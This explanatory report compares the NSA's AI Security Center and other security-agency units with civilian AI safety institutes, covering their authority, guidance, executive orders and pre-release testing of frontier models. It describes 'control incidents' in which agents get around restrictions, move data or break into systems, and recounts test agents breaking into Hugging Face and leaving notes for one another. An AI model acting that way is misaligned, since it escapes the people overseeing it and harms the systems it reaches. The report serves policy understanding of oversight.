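# AI security units in intelligence and defense agencies, compared with civilian AI safety institutes

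## The government bodies that study advanced AI, and what they need

Since 2023, several governments have set up teams to test the most capable AI systems and study how to secure them. Some teams are in civilian departments, such as Britain's science department and the US Department of Commerce. Others are in intelligence, defense or cyber agencies, or answer mainly to them. The best known of these is the AI Security Center at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and much of it consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

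### Why governments wanted their own experts

The argument for in-house expertise predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI and should build the means to measure it themselves. Otherwise, they predicted, the knowledge gap between governments and companies would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and legislators would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking." They expected officials to study what any paying customer could use, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work.

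Two years later the British government also wanted to examine AI models before their release. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The leading AI companies were running most of the tests on their own systems, and no government could verify the results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a small team that the prime minister had created that spring, described the danger as AI companies "marking their own homework." It sought early access because an outside examiner who sees a model only after its release learns of a dangerous ability at the same time as everyone else.

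The British government was badly placed to test advanced AI models. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right." Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the Taskforce, thought this could not be allowed to remain true, but by his own count it nearly was. When he arrived in June 2023, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of frontier experience between them, up from Rajkumar's three. Total years of experience is a crude measure, and Hogarth qualified it himself, but the increase does show that a government can hire such people quickly when the prime minister wants it done. It was not yet clear whether they could test models well.

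The UK government also held that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security, because some evaluations need knowledge that only a state has. This is a direct reason to involve the intelligence agencies. To judge whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that secret.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the "immense expertise" that reliable evaluation requires. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by submitting safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Officials would still set the limits, employ experts to assess each case and run independent tests. Those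 who think governments can catch up disagree with this view about how much the state must do itself, but both approaches require the state to have people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

### The five parts of state capacity

State capacity on AI is a government's own ability to understand, test and act on advanced AI. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on institutions for governing AI, divides it into technical infrastructure and the people who can interpret what that infrastructure produces. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal for developers to disclose safety information to governments, adds legal authority, organizational resources and the ability to keep sensitive information safe. Together with what the institutes themselves have asked for, these can be grouped into five parts.

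1. People. A government needs staff who can design a test, run it and notice when the result is misleading. Hogarth called frontier researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire, because companies want them too.
2. Computing power. Testers may have to run a large model many thousands of times, adapt it with further training, or examine its internal workings, and all of this takes specialized chips.
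3. Access to models. The most useful form is pre-release access, a developer's permission for a government body to test a model before others can use it. Depth matters as well as timing: a tester who can only type questions into a finished product will miss things that one who can switch off its safeguards will find.
4. Authority. This means legal power to demand information or tests, or to act on the results. Standing with ministers and companies can partly substitute for it, for as long as it lasts.
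5. Lasting money. Researchers will not leave good jobs for a body that may close next year, and evaluation methods take years to mature. In 2023 the UK government promised to keep its institute's funding level for the rest of the decade, on condition that the institute could show a continuing need.

Weakness in one part limits the others. Staff without access can study only what is already public, and testers with access but no authority can do little about a serious danger except tell the developer. The ability to protect secrets is not listed as a separate part because it affects all the others, especially access, since a company will hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a body that might leak it.

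### Two civilian institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of Hogarth's Taskforce. In November 2023 the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and on 14 February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. It mainly tests leading models, before and after release, for abilities such as assisting cyberattacks or evading human control, and also researches safeguards. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, as Hogarth reported in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and had published Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations. It now has over 100 technical staff and priority use of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. By December 2025 it had evaluated over 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural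 Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

The American counterpart, CAISI, also dates from November 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long developed technical standards, to evaluate advanced models and write standards for their safety (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 the name became CAISSI, to fit President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence." The department assigned the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It also assesses foreign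 models for hidden weaknesses. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. The claim about publishing is slightly too strong, since NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do.

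Neither body is a regulator. The UK government ruled out from the start that its institute would certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and CAISI works through agreements that companies may decline. Of the five parts, authority is where both are weakest. But according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), government status brought the early institutes legitimacy, money and talent, and may have given them access to sensitive information that other agencies would not share with a private organization. The study also credits that status with lowering the risk that one industry captures the institutes' agenda, though it counts their relationship with companies as an unsolved problem.

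The civilian institutes have always worked with the security agencies. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board alongside Bengio, and the Commerce Department told CAISI to develop its tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The two kinds of body differ in who runs them and what rules they operate under.

### National security units and the rules they work under

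Spy agencies are interested in AI because of two of their activities, signals intelligence and cyber defense. Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from the electronic signals and systems of foreign targets, such as their communications, radars and weapons. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence* describes the agency's mission as supplying this intelligence to policymakers and the military. Cyber defense means finding and fixing weaknesses in one's own computers and networks, and detecting intruders. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help with both activities, and could help a hostile state just as well.

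The main units are few:

- The NSA's AI Security Center (AISC), which the agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced in September 2023, gathers the NSA's AI security work into one place, as described in MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of GCHQ, advises British organizations on securing their systems, AI included.
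- The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the UK government launched in November 2024, joins the government with the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and the firm Plexal, as LASR (2024) announced.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help.

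These units can work in secret. In the United States, the rules for doing so come from *Classified National Security Information*, an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. The law restricts classified information to people the government has approved. Under the order, an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it belongs to one of several listed subjects, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is to national security, Secret if that damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave." Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

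The subjects that officials may classify under the order include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security, so the results of a government hacking test can easily qualify. A company's own model does not fall under the order merely because it is dangerous, since the government neither made nor controls it. Officials may also classify a collection of individually public facts if the collection reveals something new. If they cannot name an earlier release date, the default is ten years, so a test classified in 2026 could stay hidden until long after the models it measured had gone out of use. The order forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see the material have little chance of knowing whether officials have obeyed.

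A security clearance is a federal agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) describes how people get one. Candidates can't apply on their own; an agency must sponsor them, normally after offering a job that requires access. Investigators examine the candidate's background, and the agency then judges whether the candidate is trustworthy. Clearance holders can see a particular document only after signing a nondisclosure agreement and showing a "need to know," meaning that their work requires it. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify. In compelling circumstances, an agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access if it can investigate the previous ten years of that person's life.

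The citizenship rule is probably the most awkward of these for AI work. Hogarth described the UK AISI's evaluation team as recruiting from around the world. An American unit that wanted to do the same for classified work would have to turn many of those people away or seek an exception for each. But an agency like the NSA already has a large cleared workforce, secure buildings and a settled budget, which a new civilian institute must acquire or do without.

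Can agencies that already have money, cleared staff and secrecy provide state capacity on AI faster, or more durably, than new civilian institutes? The question became practical in the United States on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order puts national security agencies in charge of designing the framework for evaluating AI risks. If very capable AI arrives soon, governments will have little time to build new bodies and will have to rely largely on the experts, model access and legal powers they already have. Whichever institution is in place by then will also decide, in practice, which dangers officials look for and how much the public hears about what they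 find.

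## What the NSA's AI Security Center does

General Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AISC on 28 September 2023. The agency had recently finished a study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing," as Breaking Defense reported. The three verbs correspond roughly to three kinds of attack: corrupting the data a model learns from, tricking a working model into doing something its owner has forbidden, and extracting secrets from it. Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American models. The NSA set up the center to serve a fairly small group, made up of the agencies that run national security systems and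 the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. Hospitals and banks can read the center's published advice, but they were not its intended customers.

He put the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because he considered AI security mainly a cybersecurity job. The Collaboration Center handles the agency's dealings with companies and shares what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. It also offers free security services to any company with defense contracts or access to non-public defense information. The AISC therefore started with established industry contacts, which a new civilian institute has to build. In its research journal, the NSA (2025) places the center within its Cybersecurity Directorate and describes a mixed staff of specialists in cybersecurity, mathematics and AI. By October 2026 the agency had renamed it the Super Intelligence Security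 Center, and CAISI's newest name reflects the same change in vocabulary.

### Legal authority

The center's authority comes from the NSA director's second job as National Manager for National Security Systems. These systems are the computers and networks the government uses for military and intelligence work, including those that carry classified data. The role dates from a 1990 presidential directive. On 12 June 2026 President Trump replaced that directive and a 2022 memorandum, and restated the role in the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), known as NSPM-12.

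Under NSPM-12, the director runs a technical center that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems, approves security products and standards for them, and can ask other agencies for information about them. In an emergency, he can order an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system, even if a contractor operates it. For example, if NSA analysts learned that a foreign service could feed hidden instructions to an AI tool on a military network, the director could order the department to switch the tool off. He could not use this power to make the developer change the model or stop selling it to others.

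Trump also narrowed the role. The Committee on National Security Systems, chaired by a member of the White House's National Security Council staff, now issues the standing rules. The NSA director has one of its four seats; the others belong to the Secretary of War (as the defense secretary is now called), the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget director. Trump told the committee to decide which of the NSA director's existing binding directives to keep as its own, after which the director is to withdraw his versions. But the NSA supplies the committee's permanent staff, which probably gives it more influence than its single seat suggests.

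The memorandum also makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. Some of the rules for classified networks therefore come from NIST, the civilian body that houses CAISI. The AISC does not appear in NSPM-12. Its advice can become binding on classified systems if the committee or the director adopts it, but it is not binding on anyone else.

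### From intelligence to help for developers

The center's work with AI companies starts from what the NSA learns abroad. Kristina Walter, then head of the Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that when the NSA learned that a state was targeting AI companies or trying to misuse their models, her team would tell the developers so that they could disrupt the activity. A developer might close the accounts or fix the weakness involved. Walter's organization had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years, but for AI she wanted a small number of close partnerships with the biggest developers. She also planned to publish advisories jointly with the AI companies so that other organizations could use the information.

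Neither the number of private warnings nor what developers did with them is public, so outsiders cannot say how well this half of the process works. The public half is easier to follow, and an advisory from September 2026 is a good example.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks and infrastructure, warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American developers' models on an "industrial scale." Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a leading model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training data. Its own model then acquires some of the leading model's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

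An American developer can see suspicious questions arriving at its own servers, but it may find it much harder to work out who is behind a group of accounts. An intelligence agency could help most with that. The NSA's notice credits the agency as a whole, so the AISC's share of the work is unclear, though the president had asked for the center's help against distillation three months earlier.

### The main publications

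The NSA has steadily published guidance on AI, according to its news archive and 2026 notices. The table lists the main documents by announcement date.

| Announced | Title | Issued by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | AISC, with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain | Running AI systems that another organization built |
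| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | AISC, with US and allied agencies | Protecting the data used to train and run AI |
| 3 December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | NSA, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others | AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as power plants |
| 30 April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Australia's cyber agency, with the NSA and others | AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions |
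| 20 May 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* | AISC | A common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data |
| 3 September 2026 | *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene* | NSA | Basic defenses against attackers who use AI |
| 8 September 2026 | Joint advisory on AI companies based in China | NSA, FBI and CISA | Distillation of American models |
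| 20 October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | AISC, CAISI, CISA and others | Accidents while training or testing AI |

The NSA names only other government agencies as partners. These documents include none of Walter's planned joint advisories with AI developers, although a developer may have contributed without credit.

The October 2026 guidance covers "control incidents," which the NSA (2026) describes as cases in which AI agents take significant actions in the real world that their users did not intend. In the agency's three examples, an agent gets around restrictions to reach systems or tools it should not use, moves sensitive data without permission, or finds and exploits a weakness to break into a system.

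A company might be testing an agent's hacking skills on a network it believes is isolated when its security team notices the agent contacting an outside server. The guidance can help the team recognize this as a control incident, which it might otherwise have filed as a software fault. The ten recommended practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from such an incident. A team that has worked through them beforehand should know how to judge the incident's seriousness, contain the agent and report what happened. The guidance is voluntary and is most useful before the first test begins.

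Most of the AISC's public work is practical advice of this kind for security staff, and much of it would apply to any organization that uses AI. The civilian agencies could probably have written a good part of it, and two of them contributed in October. The center's special contribution should be its knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing, but readers without a clearance cannot judge how much of that knowledge went into the advice. The public list is also incomplete because the NSA restricts some of its security guidance to people with a defense access card.

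All eight documents are advice or warnings. None reports how a particular model performed in a test, the kind of finding that made the civilian institutes known.

### What two presidents asked of the center

In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which gave the NSA 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much AI models could help with offensive hacking. The NSA was to do this through the AISC, together with the civilian US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

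President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. Trump kept the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of pre-deployment review.

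Five of NSPM-11's tasks involve the NSA:

- Partnerships with AI developers, within 120 days. The NSA director, acting through the AISC, shares this task with the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. They are to help "willing" companies protect the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-teaming (exercises in which testers attack a system as an enemy would), vetting of personnel, security research that companies cannot do alone, and better protection for data centers.
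- A joint strategy for managing AI risks, within 120 days, with basic security practices for all the defense and intelligence agencies.
- Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI used in national security, also within 120 days, at whatever level of classification is appropriate.
- Shared exchanges of AI data and models that the agencies can reach from their separate secure networks, to be started within 120 days.
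- A plan for computing power, within 90 days, including secure AI facilities and a test range. White House officials lead this one, in coordination with the NSA director and others.

Trump's memorandum names the AISC once, for the partnerships, and gives the other tasks to senior officials, usually several at a time. It also makes all of the work depend on available funding. Small Wars Journal's conclusion that the memorandum formally positions the AISC at the center of AI defense across the national security agencies therefore seems too strong.

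Still, the partnerships could matter a great deal. A developer worried about spies among its employees can check references and criminal records, but not counterintelligence files. Joint red-teaming would let NSA hackers try to steal a model before a foreign service does. Companies can decline the partnerships, but the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, which may make some companies more willing to take part.

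The testing in Biden's NSM-25 was meant to find out what a model could do for an attacker, while the methods in Trump's NSPM-11 are mainly for checking whether the AI that defense and intelligence agencies use is secure and works as required. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, and it gives CAISI no part in the work. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, covers judging which new models are dangerous.

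### Progress on the 120-day tasks

The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. The clearest public signs of progress concern the partnerships. On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to leading AI developers and wanted "access to all the models" (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). He connected the talks with the White House's plan for voluntary testing, but did not name the companies or say whether any of them had let the NSA use an unreleased model.

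Defense One (2026) lists three ways the NSA could have "access" to a company's model. The agency could use the model through a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government environment, or receive it to test the security of classified networks. In the first case, the NSA would be little more than an important customer and could not see how the model works inside. An announcement of access would therefore not, on its own, show that the company and the agency are red-teaming anything together.

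Small Wars Journal also mentions an arrangement involving Anthropic, in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models for national security use. It suggests that NSPM-11 would extend this approach to other companies. If this account is right, at least one partnership of roughly the kind Trump asked for existed before the memorandum. The September advisory on distillation is further evidence that the NSA shares threat intelligence about AI, though publishing a warning is easier than building a partnership.

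Neither the strategy nor the test methods appear among the titles the NSA added to its public catalogue between late July and late November 2026. This is weak evidence that the work is late, because White House officials review both documents before publication, the test methods may stay partly or wholly classified, and another department could publish either one. Related guidance on incidents during testing came out in October, 17 days after the deadline. It explains how to handle a test that goes wrong, but Trump had asked for standard ways to run tests. The data and model exchanges would operate on secure networks, where the public would not see them.

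### The 2026 reorganization

While these deadlines were running, the NSA began to reorganize. In early September 2026, Army General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate had confirmed in March as head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told the workforce that five "mission centers" would replace the agency's existing directorates. The centers cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). Rudd allowed 30 days to make the changes, and a former official expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027. The NSA had already chosen a head for the AI center, but Matishak did not have the person's name.

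Rudd's main aim is to get intelligence to forces in the field faster. Matishak's sources said that Rudd and Kosiba knew the speed of the change would "break things" and expected to fix them along the way. About ten years earlier, an NSA reorganization called NSA21 tried to combine the agency's offensive and defensive work. Current and former officials told Matishak that it had failed and left the bureaucracy more confused.

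Nakasone thinks the new overhaul is "probably necessary." He told a security conference in October that the world had changed too much for the NSA to stay as it was, but that the result would depend on how its leaders carried out the overhaul (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He is now on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the NSA would like to examine.

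It is unclear where the AISC will sit once the reorganization is finished. Matishak could not establish what would happen to its parent organization, the Collaboration Center. In November 2026 the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page still placed the AISC there, but the page is poor evidence of where the AISC will end up because much of it is older text with "AI" changed to "SI," including a reference to "decades-long SI expertise."

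If the AISC moves into the cybersecurity mission center, it will probably continue much as before, close to the companies it advises and to the people who track foreign hackers. Moving it into the AI mission center could bring it more money and attention from the director, but could also put the staff who look for weaknesses in AI systems under a chief whose main job is to deploy those systems quickly. The NSA has not said publicly how the AI center will divide its effort between using AI and securing it. Neither move would change the AISC's legal position, because the powers of the National Manager belong to the NSA's director, whichever chief the AISC reports to.

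## How US agencies test AI models before release

The US government's testing of unreleased AI models began at a civilian body, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). In August 2024 the institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out the other leading developers.

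CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch.

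Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, so that its testers see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Anyone who steals the model or gets past its refusals can use the abilities those safeguards are meant to block.

The security agencies had a role in this civilian arrangement. CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose experts from across the government regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. Staff from other agencies may also take part in the tests. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the "unclassified evaluations" that the Commerce Department had assigned to CAISI a year earlier. On paper, a company could deal with one civilian office and still have its model examined by people with access to classified information.

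Three days after the announcement, CAISI took the web page down because of "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). The title comes from a Post source's description of the conflict between the Commerce Department and national security aides over who should assess new models. The national cyber director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, had proposed a testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should obviously take part but should not be in charge of all the testing, since companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty.

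### The tests with Mythos

The argument had become urgent because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from general release and set up Project Glasswing, a group of technology firms and other companies that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical software. US intelligence agencies also tested Mythos through Glasswing.

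Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, described the results at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Citing General Rudd, the NSA's director, he said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks.

An unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, but said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Exploiting a vulnerability, such as a flaw in a login program, means using it to get access, often by combining it with other flaws and getting past whoever is watching the network. The official did not repeat Warner's phrase "almost all." The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

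Neither account gives the starting conditions, which greatly affect what the result means. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably gave Mythos some initial access. If so, the exercise measured what an intruder could do once inside. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Warner's version is secondhand and probably too strong. The weaker version, which is backed by an official, is still serious because an AI system needed only hours to find holes in networks that the government works hard to protect.

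A civilian institute could hardly run this kind of test alone, because it requires authority over the networks, clearance to see them and the skill to judge what the model finds. The NSA has all three, and it has continued to use Mythos to test the defenses of military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump planned to sign an order on testing on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference, that the signed order involves the Secretary of Commerce, whereas the draft went directly to the head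 of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but ultimately lost.

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the testing rules. It gave three departments 60 days to write the details: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department (acting through NIST).

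Their first product is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and officials from the Department of War. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on that list, and section 3 does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing these companies' models for nearly two years.

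Read strictly, the wording means that the director only sets the threshold, and "the Federal Government" then works out with the developer whether a particular model has crossed it. Defense One describes the director as deciding which systems qualify, which is probably right in practice, since the agency that sets the threshold is the natural one to apply it.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

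1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early.

The window ends when the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The public may get the model much later or never. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and software companies, find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Trump also told CISA in the order to help get covered models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities where appropriate.

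Section 3 of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under it.

### One imaginary model

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in early March. Heron is closed, meaning that customers can use it only through the company's own service. The developer wants to release it to 40 partner companies on 1 May and to the public on 1 June.

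In mid-March the developer asks officials whether Heron counts as covered, and they run the benchmark. The real tasks are secret, but a plausible one would put Heron in a copy of a company network and measure how much of it Heron can take over without human help. Heron's score passes the threshold, and the NSA's director designates it as covered. The developer learns the result but perhaps not the reasons, because officials share assessments "as appropriate" and only employees with clearances could see classified details.

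On 1 April, the earliest date the 30-day window allows, the developer gives the government access. Agencies spend April trying Heron on systems they care about and tell the developer which safeguards failed. Meanwhile, officials and the developer review the list of 40 partners. Officials might object to a few and suggest adding an electricity company. On 1 May the partners get Heron and have a month to find and repair flaws before everyone else can use it.

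Heron does not pass or fail at any stage of this process. If the testers discover on 28 April that Heron can shut down a hospital's computers, they can ask the developer to wait, but the order allows the developer to refuse. The order has no rule for May, so the developer chooses the public release date. If the developer had never contacted the government in March, the order would not have required it to do anything.

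### The August 2026 framework

The departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that have seen the rules must largely rely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

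OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft of the text, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The White House accepted their request to continue A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model) without government interference.

The fullest account of the framework's final version is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks." A source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know what I mean." This may work for the three or four companies that talk to the White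 House every week, but a smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model qualifies.

Some of the leaked details would change what happens to Heron in April. Officials from several agencies would review the model together in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who used it. The developer's employees would have only limited access during the review. The officials would want a version of Heron as close as possible to the one the public will get.

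Agencies that ask for a nearly finished model can test the safeguards that users will meet, but by then the launch is scheduled and major repairs are hardest to make. They also miss the months in which the developer was using the model internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review in the weeks before launch would have come too late to prevent an incident like this. Nolan notes that the limit on employees' access could restrict a company's internal use of its own model, but only while the review lasts.

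The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios' sources, the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A check before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem late.

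Trump's AI framework also leaves out the strongest Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Review is voluntary, and those companies don't need the American government's approval. Some American makers of open models are unhappy with the framework because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

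It isn't clear which companies take part. Nolan wrote that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted that the White House announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described one. The NSA deputy director's remarks in late August did not establish that companies had started submitting models under the framework. CAISI's five agreements are still the only public record of which developers have promised early access. Meta is not among them, and the White House pressed it in June to submit its models for review, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

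### Models that officials held back

Officials intervened in two launches before the framework existed. Shortly after the June order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model derived from the more powerful Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled them for every customer to comply. A warning from Amazon about how a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted the controls, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

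Anthropic said the security concern did not justify the restriction, but it agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters, look for security risks proactively and work with officials on protocols. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organizations.

OpenAI followed on 26 June, when it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said that officials had asked for the limited launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company also said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default." OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

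These two cases are well documented because the companies spoke about them, but there may be others. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared the practice to "a secret regulatory regime" and said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

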